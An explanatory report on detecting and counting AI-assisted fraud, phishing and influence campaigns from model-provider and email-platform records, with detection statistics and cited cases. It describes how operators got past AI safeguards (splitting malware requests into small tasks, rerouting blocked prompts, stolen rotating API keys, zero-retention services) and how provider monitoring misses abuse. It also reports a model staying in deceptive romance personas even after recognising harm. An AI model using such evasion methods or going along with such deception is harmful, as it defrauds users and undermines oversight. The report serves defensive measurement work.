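# Combining Provider-Side and Recipient-Side Telemetry to Monitor AI Misuse

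## How an AI-assisted campaign leaves evidence in different places

Monitoring AI misuse means finding out who uses AI models for fraud, phishing, computer intrusion and similar abuse, and how often. Phishing messages impersonate a trusted person or organisation to obtain passwords or money. Several organisations each hold part of the evidence, and they seldom see one another's records. A model provider, a company that runs an AI model and gives users access to it, can see what a fraudster typed but not the inbox that receives the resulting email. The email service has the message but not the request that produced it, and the victim's bank has a record of the payment but usually neither the message nor the request.

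Telemetry is the data a system automatically collects about its own use, such as logs, message metadata and account details. Provider-side telemetry consists of the model provider's records of users' prompts, outputs, accounts, payments and network addresses. Recipient-side telemetry comes from where the abuse arrives, namely email and messaging platforms, security products and the people targeted. Victim reports are complaints to the police, a regulator, a bank or a platform, so they exist only when someone decides to complain. Because one operator may hold twenty accounts and send a million messages, the natural unit for counting is the campaign, a set of abusive acts by one operator with a common aim.

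### One campaign, step by step

Suppose an operator wants to get into customers' accounts at Larkfield Bank, an invented bank. The operator opens an account with a model provider and asks for a polite notice about a blocked payment, in three languages. The provider now has the prompts, the drafts, the account's email address and the network addresses the operator connected from. (An operator who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, leaves no such record.) The fraud is not obvious from this record, because a real bank's staff might ask for much the same text. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) point out in *The PPOu Framework* that researchers often cannot tell whether a single output is malicious without knowing how it reaches and affects real people.

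Account details are sometimes more revealing than prompts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts used to draft short, formal emails from invented academics and conference organisers. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Such an address is an indicator, a detail that another party can search for in its own records.

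The operator next registers a web domain that resembles the bank's and builds a copy of its login page. The registrar, the company that sells the domain, records a name, contact details and a date, though the name may be false. Anyone could once see much of this through a public lookup service, but because of European data protection law the service now often omits the registrant's name, address and phone number, and sometimes the date. Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, studied 690,502 phishing domains over 39 months and classed 66.1% as registered for phishing. The rest belonged to legitimate sites that attackers had broken into, so their registration records lead to innocent owners.

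The model provider learns more about this step when the operator hands more of the work to the model. In the invented campaign, the operator does it by hand. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes a Russian espionage operator who used automated workflows to research and register domains, set up the hosting, send the phishing emails and watch for successful compromises. A provider in that position can follow nearly the whole campaign.

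Once the messages go out, the receiving email platform logs the sending address, the time, the links and the recipients, but only for its own users, so a campaign that reaches three platforms looks like three smaller ones. Each recipient has one copy of the message. For example, *A fake ChatGPT billing email is after your OpenAI password* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a fake bill for $23.80 with a Google link that led to an imitation of OpenAI's login page. Such a message may contain nothing that shows whether a person or a model wrote it.

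When recipients click a link to the operator's website, the email platform can no longer see what they do, but the impersonated bank may be able to see them arrive. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, found that phishing pages often load images and scripts directly from the servers of the company they imitate. Working with a large financial services company, they used those requests to track visits to 404,628 phishing addresses over a year, and counted 4.8 million victims who visited the pages. When recipients write back instead, the model provider may see their replies. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes an investment scam, probably run from Cambodia, whose operators often pasted in messages they appeared to have received from targets and asked ChatGPT to continue the conversation. The provider then has messages from people who may never have used its service.

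When the operator logs in with a stolen password and moves money, the bank records the time, the amount and the receiving account, but its records may not show that an email started the fraud. Oest and colleagues could link phishing to fraud only because they had the visits to the phishing pages, 68,502 reported emails, and the company's own records of compromised accounts and fraudulent transactions. They found that at least 7.42% of the visitors gave up their credentials and later suffered a fraudulent transaction.

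Last, the victim may complain. Victims tend to under-report cybercrime, and the police learn only what the victim knows, which seldom includes anything about a model. A complaint can also reach a scammer instead of the police. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fraud network that targeted people who had already lost money to scams. A website linked to the network imitated the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, and visitors who clicked "file a complaint" were sent to a Telegram chat with an impostor.

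### Placing the records

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) introduced three terms for the stages of a scam, following an investigation into a fake-job network. The ping is the cold contact, the zing is the attempt to stir up enthusiasm, and the sting is the extraction of money. OpenAI has since broadened the zing to cover any strong emotion, including alarm about an unpaid bill, and the sting to cover valuable information as well as money, so the terms also fit phishing. In the Larkfield campaign, the email is the ping, its warning about a blocked payment is the zing, and the imitation login page begins the sting.

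The table arranges the records by step and stage. "Fully" applies only to an organisation's own customers or a person's own case, and it assumes that someone looks at the records. The table has no column for the registrar or the hosting company, although they hold the best record of the second step.

| Step | Model provider | Email or messaging platform | Bank | Victim | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
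| Operator drafts the message with a model (before contact) | Fully | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all | Not at all |
| Operator registers a domain and builds the page (before contact) | Partly: if the operator asks the model for help | Not at all | Partly: test visits, if the page loads the bank's images | Not at all | Not at all |
| Operator sends the messages (ping, often with the zing) | Partly: the text, not its delivery | Fully | Not at all | Partly: one copy | Not at all |
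| Target visits the page or replies (zing) | Partly: replies that the operator pastes in | Partly: replies, not what the target types on the page | Partly: visits, if the page loads the bank's images | Fully | Not at all |
| Operator takes the password and the money (sting) | Partly: what the operator writes about it | Not at all | Fully for the transfer, not for the deception | Partly: the loss, sometimes late | Not at all |
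| Victim reports it (afterwards) | Not at all | Partly: if the victim reports the message there | Partly: if the victim disputes the payment | Fully | Partly: the complaints that reach them |

In real cases, the evidence is patchier than the table suggests. In the fake-job network, the operators used ChatGPT mostly to translate conversations already under way and less often to write cold-contact messages. The first WhatsApp messages to new recruits did not appear to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI saw the ping from the receiving end partly by luck, because one of the randomly sent text messages reached an investigator's phone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that operators may use different AI models at different points in their work. In that case, the evidence marked "fully" in the table's first row would be split among several companies.

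The records also become available at different times. Oest and colleagues found that the average phishing attack lasted 21 hours from the first to the last victim visit. Anti-phishing organisations detected it about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings peaked seven hours later. After detection, 37.73% of victim traffic was still to come. Lim and colleagues found that blocklists took a median of 16.3 days to pick up a domain registered for phishing. The two results are compatible because Lim and colleagues measured from registration, when a domain may still be unused, while Oest and colleagues measured from the first visit. A victim's complaint the following week arrives too late to stop a typical attack, though it can still help in counting attacks.

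### Catching an operator and measuring abuse

An investigator can stop a campaign with a single good lead, but counting campaigns is a different task. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), a tip from WhatsApp started the investigation, and the company banned a network of accounts that very likely operated from Cambodia. OpenAI still could not determine how much money the victims lost. The scammers' own messages suggested hundreds of targets, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars, but the company could not verify this.

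To measure how many such networks were active, how many people they reached and whether the number is rising, an analyst needs to know something about the cases that nobody caught. Goldstein and Sastry list frequency as a separate question from who misuses a model and for what, and they warn that any analysis of detected cases is biased if undetected cases differ systematically from them. Here, careless operators get caught more often, so they are overrepresented among detected cases.

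A count of bans does not measure the rate of abuse. In October 2025 WPTV, a Florida television station, reported OpenAI's total of more than 40 malicious networks disrupted since early 2024. That total grows when abuse grows, but also when the company gains users, hires investigators or improves its detectors. It also grows when a banned operator returns with new accounts and loses those too, and OpenAI says scam centres often try to return. Complaint counts have the same weakness, since a police publicity drive can double them without any increase in crime.

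A trend in one provider's bans is not a reliable measure of a trend in attacks. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and reports that AI-assisted phishing fell 8.6% while some techniques for use inside a compromised network rose. Anthropic interprets this as attackers using AI later in their attacks, which may well be right. But the sample includes only bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and phishing would also have fallen in this data if phishers had moved to another company's model. The fall is therefore weak evidence about how much AI-written phishing reaches inboxes.

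Even a ratio can mislead if both counts come from one observer. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. If OpenAI recognised every attempt to identify a scam but only half of the uses by scammers, the true ratio would be at most 1.5 to 1.

### Four measures

Four terms describe how good a detector is and what a count means. Each depends on a case definition, which is a written rule for what counts as a case. For example, a hypothetical provider might have 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to scammers.

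Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector finds. If it flags 80 of the 100 scammers, its sensitivity is 80%.

The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that a detector wrongly flags. If it flags 999 of 99,900 honest accounts, the rate is 1%.

Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. The detector flagged 1,079 accounts, and 80 of them are scammers, so the value is about 7%. It is this low because scammers are rare, even though the detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of other accounts. With 1,000 scammers among the 100,000 accounts, the same detector would have a positive predictive value of about 45%.

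The denominator is the amount of use or exposure that an analyst divides a count by to get a rate. If Larkfield Bank receives 300 fraud complaints in a year when it has one million customers, and 450 the next year when it has two million, complaints rise by half but the rate falls from 30 to 22.5 per 100,000 customers.

Someone who knows a detector's sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f* can estimate the number of true cases from the number of flagged accounts. If *F* of *N* accounts are flagged, the estimate is (*F* − *fN*) / (*s* − *f*), which here gives (1,079 − 1,000) / 0.79 = 100. When abuse is rare, a small error in *f* can change the estimate a lot. If the provider believes that *f* is 0.9% when it is really 1%, the formula returns 226, more than double the true number. A detector may therefore be good enough to find suspects even if it gives a nearly useless estimate of how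 many there are.

Published figures for these measures need the same care. The traffic that Oest and colleagues could see covered 39.1% of the known phishing hostnames aimed at the brand, which is a sensitivity measured against an incomplete list. Capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists, is one way to estimate how many hostnames are missing. Sensitivity can also change with the size of the campaign. *Tracking What Works* (2026) presents a method for finding campaigns that spread password-stealing malware. For fake Adobe and Windows-activation software, the method found every known campaign with more than ten infections but did worse on smaller ones.

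Positive predictive value depends on the case definition. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that 68% of the emails that employees reported as phishing were phishing, or 79% if spam counts as a correct report. *PhishLumos* (2025), a system that starts from one phishing address and looks for the rest of the campaign, found 77,391 new addresses, and at least one of 90 security engines later flagged 80.5% of them. That figure may overstate precision because a flag from one engine is a lenient test, or understate it because some of the unflagged addresses may be phishing pages that no engine had yet caught.

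A detector's sensitivity depends heavily on whether it is measured by attacks or by victims. In Oest and colleagues' data, the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89.13% of victims. A detector that caught every attack outside that tenth but none within it would have a sensitivity of 90% by attacks and about 11% by victims.

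## What model providers can see

A model provider often has the earliest record of a campaign, made before the operator contacts any target. But that record is mixed in with other users' conversations, and most of what a fraudster types looks like ordinary work. Software or a person has to notice the record, connect it with the operator's other accounts and judge it to be abuse, and then the company has to decide to publish the case. Cases drop out at every stage in ways that are not random.

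### From a request to a published case

Detection often starts with classifiers, programs that score prompts and outputs for signs of prohibited use. Google uses them to limit abuse of its Gemini models, and it also builds protections into the models and disables malicious accounts. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators followed up, partly because a military institute was going to do the work, and found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models.

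Classifiers work best on openly harmful requests. Anthropic's model, Claude, refused nine out of ten such requests from an Iranian operator who was building malware and a phishing portal, but the safeguards were less effective when the operator split the work into small web-development tasks. Email fraud is even harder to stop, because a classifier strict enough to block the Larkfield notice would also keep real banks from drafting theirs.

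Account details can reveal an operator even when the text does not. Anthropic looks for irregular patterns in metadata to find networks of accounts that resell or disguise access, and it can require suspicious users to prove their identity. Common signs are disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and logins routed through other people's home internet connections. None of these proves fraud. Many honest people use a VPN, which hides a user's network address, and someone in a country where the model is unavailable may use all of these methods just to write software.

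A provider can also study use in bulk without having staff read individual conversations. In one design, a model summarizes each conversation without personal details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. If hundreds of accounts asked for nearly identical messages about unpaid road tolls, the analysts would see one large group. The minimum size protects privacy but also hides small campaigns.

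Some leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on the methods of the team that investigates misuse, lists detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public information as sources of leads. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary group, led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI warned Anthropic about an operator who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban, and Anthropic then found a network writing fake grassroots posts in Kenya. OpenAI receives leads too, and its Cambodian scam case began with one from WhatsApp.

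Investigators next read the flagged activity and try to work out who is behind it. Operators sometimes reveal details about themselves to the model. Iranian users who had hidden their location told Claude where they worked and what their jobs were. OpenAI found that some members of a romance-scam network in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice.

Linking accounts takes more work, and it determines how many operators a provider counts. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to write fake news, and also a single account used to resell access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. Shared infrastructure is a useful clue. About 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency looked independent until investigators found that they shared one hosting setup, which they traced to one Claude account. But a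 shared network address is weak evidence if it belongs to a commercial VPN with thousands of other users. Linking can also identify accounts that look innocent on their own. Of nine accounts that Anthropic tied to a Russian group developing armed drones, eight had been used only for ordinary freelance work, so a detector that judged each account separately would probably not have flagged those eight.

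Banned operators often regain access quickly. The operator of the virologists' platform was back within days. A ban also doesn't remove what the operator has already made. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for the state intelligence service, and the system kept running on local models after Anthropic closed the account. So providers also pass details to other companies and to the authorities, and sometimes publish indicators that anyone can search for.

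### How companies choose what to publish

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes cases that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026. They fall into seven areas: conventional weapons, biological misuse, scams and fraud, computer intrusion, surveillance, covert influence operations, and distillation (the unauthorised copying of a model's abilities). Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. The report devotes 40 pages to influence operations and four to scams and fraud, with a single fraud case. These page counts don't measure how often each kind of abuse occurs. Ordinary phishing emails are neither notable nor novel, so the selection rule excludes most phishing, however common it is.

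Anthropic chose its sample differently for its study of cyber misuse. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the 832 accounts on which the reported fall in AI-assisted phishing is based. Anthropic had banned all of them for malicious cyber activity after automated safeguards or human investigators found them. The study includes only accounts with enough detail to label the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Guru, Moix and Klein summarised each account and extracted the techniques from the summaries, which produced 13,873 observations.

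They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of the threat posed by the actor, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. Because these are added rather than multiplied, an account that produced working malware still scores highly when nobody knows of a victim. That makes sense for a team deciding what to investigate, but the score measures how worrying an account is, not how much damage it did.

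The requirement for detail probably favours long, technical sessions. That may partly explain why 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and why 69% sought help developing attack tools, mostly malware. A phisher who asks for one email in three languages leaves much less activity to label. The 832 accounts illustrate what well-documented attackers do with Claude, but they can't be used to estimate the share of all attackers who write malware.

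Unlike most model providers, Google owns an incident-response business, Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffer them. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* draws on Mandiant's work as well as on Gemini and the company's own research. The September edition covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes the main cases. In one, which Mandiant traced from the victim's side, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents' traffic came from the victim's own network addresses and so looked legitimate. In another, Google saw an alleged Chinese espionage group trying to design an automated break-in tool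 with Gemini, and disabled the group's assets.

Mandiant's clients are also a biased sample, since they are organisations that noticed a break-in and brought in specialists. They would not include a pensioner who loses money to a fake bank email. The strength of Google's approach is that it can detect attacks whose operators never used Gemini.

OpenAI's 2026 reports are collections of case studies. The February report covers influence operations and two scam networks, one running a romance scam and the other a false recovery service. OpenAI warns that its evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons between the scams it has disrupted. The June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and cartoons about data centres, tariffs and American technology. The second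 group had links to accounts on X that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI matched some of the outputs to posts on X, but found no evidence that they had spread beyond the operation's own accounts. Because the June report has a single theme, its two cases are informative about one sort of propaganda but don't show how much of the abuse of OpenAI's models is propaganda.

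### The dating-app network

The one fraud case in Anthropic's September report shows how little a single conversation may reveal. A China-based app studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

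Users in the United States swiped through a feed with about three AI personas for every real person, and could not tell them apart. The real people were gig workers, whom the studio paid per message, video call and social media follow. They did things Claude could not, such as appear on live video, which made the AI personas more convincing. A small model from another company suggested three replies at a time for the workers to choose from, scored faces for attractiveness, and moderated photos and voices. An image-editing model made the profile pictures. Users had a limited number of matches and messages, and bought coins in the app to get more.

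The studio instructed the personas never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move each conversation through fixed stages. These instructions alone did not establish deception, because a legitimate companion app, whose users know they are talking to software, may also tell its model to stay in character. The studio deceived users through its advertising and the mixed feed, neither of which appeared in any exchange. In almost every conversation Anthropic sampled, Claude answered in character. In a few, it identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance after a user disclosed a serious illness, but still replied in character.

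Other evidence was much clearer. The studio's developer documentation described a screen that appeared only while an app store was reviewing the app. The developers had varied the names in the code across more than 20 versions so that the stores' similarity checks would not link the versions to each other. The studio's servers generated fake likes and visitors and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. Someone who read only the persona traffic would have seen none of this, even with access to all 2.36 million messages.

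The studio got much of its access through resellers in China, and Anthropic says its general enforcement against account abuse often shuts down such accounts. A provider can therefore end a romance fraud by banning a reseller without recording the fraud, which makes its count of fraud cases too low. The 25,000 figure counts people who talked to a persona, and Anthropic does not report how many of them paid or how much. The app stores and payment companies would have those records. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the identities under which the studio published its apps, and told the other AI companies how the studio had used their models.

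### Where the provider's view ends

Campaign operators usually send their messages outside the provider's systems. Anthropic writes that its visibility into influence operation content "ends once it's live", after which it relies on public research and data from other platforms. Providers sometimes see more. The Russian espionage operator who automated phishing with Claude also exposed the sending, and some people who receive a suspicious message ask a chatbot about it. For most campaigns, though, the provider can count only drafts, which are a poor guide to reach. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little engagement. OpenAI found that some social media posts from one AI-generated batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none, and it attributes the difference mainly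 to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

Losses are harder still to see, even when scammers use the model to keep records. The romance scammers in Cambodia, in an operation that OpenAI calls Date Bait, used ChatGPT to write daily reports that listed each target, the staff assigned and a "kill" value, the sum they hoped to take. From these and other inputs, OpenAI inferred that the network may have been dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. It could not check either figure. Supervisors may exaggerate in reports to their bosses, and a "kill" value does not show how much a target actually paid.

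When someone uses stolen access to a model, the provider's payment and identity records are accurate but describe the victim. Customers connect their software to a model with an API key, a code that identifies the account to bill. According to Anthropic, a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties in spring 2026 used only stolen keys for a month. The activist's software rotated among the keys so that its requests mixed with those of the rightful owners. Resold access causes a similar problem because the provider sees the reseller's details, not those of the customer who typed the prompt.

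Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs. A classifier may still score each request as it arrives, but nobody can later read the conversation or compare it with others. The virologists' platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. Its developers also used Claude outside that service, through resellers and fake accounts, so investigators could read some of its content. After the bans, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic now argues that safe access to its most advanced biological capabilities will require some data retention and identity checks.

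Finally, each provider's part may look harmless when an operator divides the work among several providers, as the dating-app studio did. The company whose model suggested replies to the gig workers could have thought it was providing a writing aid. Users do not always know which provider they are using either. Anthropic found that some Chinese developers were silently passing their own customers' requests to Claude.

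### Why the number of bans changes

Guru and colleagues report that the share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Better detection could account for the entire rise in the higher-risk share of banned operators. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk operators were active in each half, and Anthropic caught 20% of both groups in the first half. It would have banned 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk operators, for a higher-risk share of 33%. If it caught 51% of the higher-risk operators and still 20% of the low-risk ones in the second half, it would have banned 255 higher-risk and 200 low-risk operators, and the share would have risen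 to 56% with no change in the operators.

Guru and colleagues reply that, in the second half, accounts more often used Claude for work inside networks they had already entered. For example, searches for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9%. A general improvement in detection would not produce that pattern, but better detection of this kind of activity would. Changes in both behavior and detection may well have contributed, and the published figures cannot separate them. The next comparison will be harder to interpret, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to catch the highest-risk actors.

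Raw totals are more erratic. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign against its models to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. One of their two main pools of fraudulent accounts held nearly 5,000, about six times as many as the whole set of 832, so one campaign can dominate a year's total. Totals also include bans for using the model from an unsupported country, even if the user did nothing else wrong. Published totals also depend on what a provider reports. OpenAI (2025) counts over 40 networks that the company had "disrupted and reported".

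Totals can also fall while abuse continues. After the first bans, the developer of the virologists' platform changed it to send biology prompts to more permissive models and wrote a test to check that prompts Claude would normally reject no longer reached Claude. The better this worked, the fewer blocked requests Anthropic would record. Anthropic also found that a bird-flu researcher used only its weakest models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. A report covering only the newest model would have missed this researcher.

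### What a provider could publish

The simplest improvement would be for the provider to publish its case definition, the number of campaigns and the number of accounts in each. It should count bans for fraud separately from bans for location or resale. It could also publish the number of active accounts and messages over the same period, so that outsiders could calculate a rate. These figures should be separate for its chat, programming and API products because people use them differently. It would also help to know how many cases began with an outside tip, and how many of those involved accounts the provider had already flagged.

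When a provider changes a classifier, it could run the old and new versions side by side for a month and publish both results. If the old one flags 400 accounts and the new one flags 600, a later count of 660 from the new classifier corresponds to about 440 from the old one. The rise is 10%, not the 65% a reader would get by comparing 660 with 400. This correction is approximate, since the two classifiers may respond differently as operators change their methods.

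To measure what the detector misses, reviewers also have to examine a random sample of accounts that it did not flag. The hypothetical provider with 100,000 accounts had 100 scammers, caught 80 and left 98,921 accounts unflagged. If reviewers check 1,000 of the unflagged accounts, they will most likely find no scammers. By a common rule of thumb, when a sample of *n* contains no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). Here that is 0.3%, or about 297 missed scammers, so the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 21%. To rule out more than 20 missed scammers, reviewers would have to read conversations from nearly 15,000 accounts, almost all of them innocent people's, and find no scammers.

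Reviewers can learn more from fewer readings by sampling heavily among accounts with borderline scores and lightly elsewhere, then weighting the results to match the whole population. They can also search a defined group over a defined period, as Anthropic did when it examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 distinct research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This count is easier to interpret than a collection of notable cases because it covers a defined population and period and includes the harmless results.

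Operators would read these statistics too, and a table of detection rates by product would help them choose models with weaker safeguards. One Chinese AI company switched its distillation work to models whose safeguards its staff judged weaker. Publishing only broad categories, after a delay of several months, would reduce this risk and still leave the figures useful.

An audit would still miss abuse that looks innocent even to a careful reader, as the dating-app personas did. It also cannot include conversations the provider never stored, so a provider should publish the share of its traffic under zero-retention agreements next to its abuse rate. If that share is 30%, the abuse rate describes only the other 70% of traffic, and operators with something to hide have a reason to seek zero-retention agreements.

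## What email and messaging platforms can see

An email platform starts to record a campaign at about the point where a model provider usually loses track of it. Its logs show much about how the operator sent the Larkfield notices but not how the operator wrote them. Much of the research on AI-written phishing tries to infer the writer from the text.

### What comes with an email

Every email carries headers, lines of routing data that most readers never see. The receiving platform uses them for three checks. SPF compares the server that delivered the message with a list of servers authorised by the sending domain's owner. DKIM verifies a cryptographic signature against a key that the owner publishes. DMARC requires the domain that passed SPF or DKIM to match the one in the visible "From" line, and lets the owner state what platforms should do with mail that fails.

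These checks make it hard to forge Larkfield Bank's own address. They do nothing against an operator who registers a similar-looking domain and sets up all three records correctly. In *Five email threats bypassing company email security*, the security company Group-IB reports that 27% of the phishing it detected in the first half of 2026 passed all three checks. The share among all phishing may be higher, since mail with clean authentication is harder to detect. In one campaign, attackers registered npmjs.help, an imitation of the site that distributes shared JavaScript code, and sent the real site's contributors fake security notices that passed every check. They used the logins they stole to put malicious code into 20 packages with 2.8 billion combined weekly downloads.

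Other attackers pass the checks by sending from a real mailbox that they have broken into. Platforms then look for subtler mismatches. In a fake Norton receipt that Group-IB analysed, the return address, the "From" address and the message ID each had a different domain, and the email had passed through a public mailing group, which no real receipt would do.

The sending server is a weaker clue than it used to be. VIPRE, another email security company, reports in its *Email Threat Trends Report* (2025) that hijacked legitimate accounts sent 33% of malicious email in the third quarter of 2025, free email services 32%, and commercial bulk mailers such as SendGrid 25%. Newly registered domains sent only 7%. Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that simple blocklists of network addresses are based on the premise that phishing comes from stable and mostly malicious servers. A platform that blocked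 SendGrid would also block a great deal of legitimate mail.

Studies differ on how often phishing relies on domains bought for the purpose. VIPRE classed 79% of phishing links as abuses of legitimate sites and 21% as newly registered domains, whereas Lim and colleagues found that about two thirds of phishing domains had been bought for the purpose. Much of the difference probably comes from where each looked. Most of VIPRE's links were open redirects, which are addresses on a legitimate site that forward the visitor to any page named in the link. The link in the email then points to an innocent company's site, and the visitor reaches the operator's own domain only after one or more redirects.

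A platform can follow the chain of links in a message, but operators try to stop it. Group-IB describes a fake Microsoft login page behind a human-verification test, which keeps automated scanners out. It also describes LogoKit, a phishing kit that uses the logo of the victim's employer, so each company sees a different page. The kit assembles the page in the victim's browser, so a scan at delivery finds nothing. Some security products therefore check a link again when the user clicks it. VIPRE detected more than 67,000 previously unseen malicious links this way in one quarter. The check also gives the platform a record of who clicked.

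Attachments are easier to examine. VIPRE's sandbox, an isolated machine that opens a file and records what it does, caught 148,000 new malicious attachments in the same quarter. But 80% of Group-IB's phishing detections had no malicious attachment. Some emails contain only a false charge and a phone number to call to dispute it, and the platform can't see anything that happens after the victim calls.

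A platform's greatest advantage over any single recipient is that it can compare mailboxes. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Group-IB saw five waves of emails carrying Phantom Stealer, a program that steals passwords. The emails reached unrelated logistics, manufacturing and technology companies on the same days, with similar subject lines about procurement. Each company received only a few odd supplier emails, but Group-IB could see emails to all of them and recognize a single campaign.

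Finally, users report messages, including phishing that the filters missed, though *Phishing in Organizations* found that about a third of the emails employees report are not phishing. Report totals also depend on whether the reports get through. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body, collects emails that the public forwards to it. According to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026), the number of email campaigns that people reported fell from 81,710 in the third quarter of 2025 to 35,583 in the first quarter of 2026, then recovered to 83,951 in the second. APWG notes that mail systems sometimes refuse to forward a phishing email because they classify it as harmful. A better outgoing filter could therefore make phishing appear to fall. Decoy mailboxes, which have no real user, avoid this problem but catch little mail aimed at a particular person.

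### Encrypted messages

With end-to-end encryption, only the devices of the people in a conversation can read it. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt private messages this way, so neither company can read the text, links or files an operator sends. WhatsApp still has an account's phone number and registration date, and can notice when a week-old account writes to hundreds of strangers. Signal keeps little more than when a user joined and last connected.

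User reports restore some of a platform's access to message text. When someone reports a contact on WhatsApp, the app sends the company that contact's most recent messages. These reports depend on the target already suspecting something. A person three weeks into a romance scam trusts the sender and sees no reason to report them, so the company is least likely to read the conversations where the fraud is working.

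Operators also move targets from email to encrypted apps. VIPRE reports this trend in business email compromise, in which an attacker poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The email platform may see only a short note from "the chief executive" asking for a mobile number. The note has no link, attachment or mention of money, so the platform has little reason to flag it. Even if it does, it can't see what the attacker asks for once the conversation moves to the other app.

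### Why the message does not identify the model

Email headers list servers and sometimes the mail program, but not the software that composed the text. Text pasted from a chatbot arrives with no record of its source. The wording may not identify the model either, because two models may answer the same request with nearly identical notices, and one model's answers may vary from day to day. A message may also be only partly AI-written. An operator may write a draft and ask a model only to fix the grammar, or rewrite half of a model's draft.

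Even a link to an AI company's website does not prove that AI produced the linked page. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied phishing pages on AI services and found that website generators accounted for about 40% of the misuse and writing assistants for about 30%. The pages on the writing assistants were plain notices such as "you have new documents", with no clear sign that AI had produced them. Attackers were mostly using the services as free web hosting.

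Careless operators sometimes leave traces of their instructions to a model in the emails they send. Wescott's *Using AI signals within malicious email for attack detection and threat hunting* collects examples from HTML, the code that sets an email's layout. One scam email contained the hidden comment "Styles removed as requested", evidently a model's reply to its user. Another contained a reminder to replace a test address before sending the email to live targets. Wescott suggests that the model may have treated the task as an authorised security test. Some fake Google alerts highlight the word "Google" in yellow. The operator probably searched a mailbox for a real alert, took a screenshot with the search term still highlighted, and gave it to a model to copy.

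Such fragments are the closest a platform gets to seeing a prompt. They can show that an operator used a model and suggest what the operator asked for, but they don't reveal the model, the account or the rest of the conversation. They also disappear once operators learn to delete them.

### The Barracuda corpus

Without direct evidence of authorship, researchers have to infer from an email's style whether an LLM wrote it. The most careful attempt so far is *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), which researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email security company Barracuda presented at the Internet Measurement Conference. The study used hundreds of thousands of emails from February 2022 to April 2025 that Barracuda had detected as spam or attacks.

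Nobody knew which of these emails a model had written, so the researchers tested the detectors on emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. They assumed that people had written almost all the text in those emails. When a detector flags one as machine-written, it is almost certainly wrong, so the share it flags is an estimate of its false-positive rate. The researchers also generated a varied set of emails with models to measure how much machine-written text each detector catches.

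Hao and colleagues ran three existing detectors over the whole corpus, and all three showed a steady rise in machine-written text after ChatGPT's release. Their headline figures come from the detector with the highest precision, which indicated that by April 2025 models had written at least about 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise. These figures can be treated as minimums because a detector that rarely flags human text but misses some machine text undercounts.

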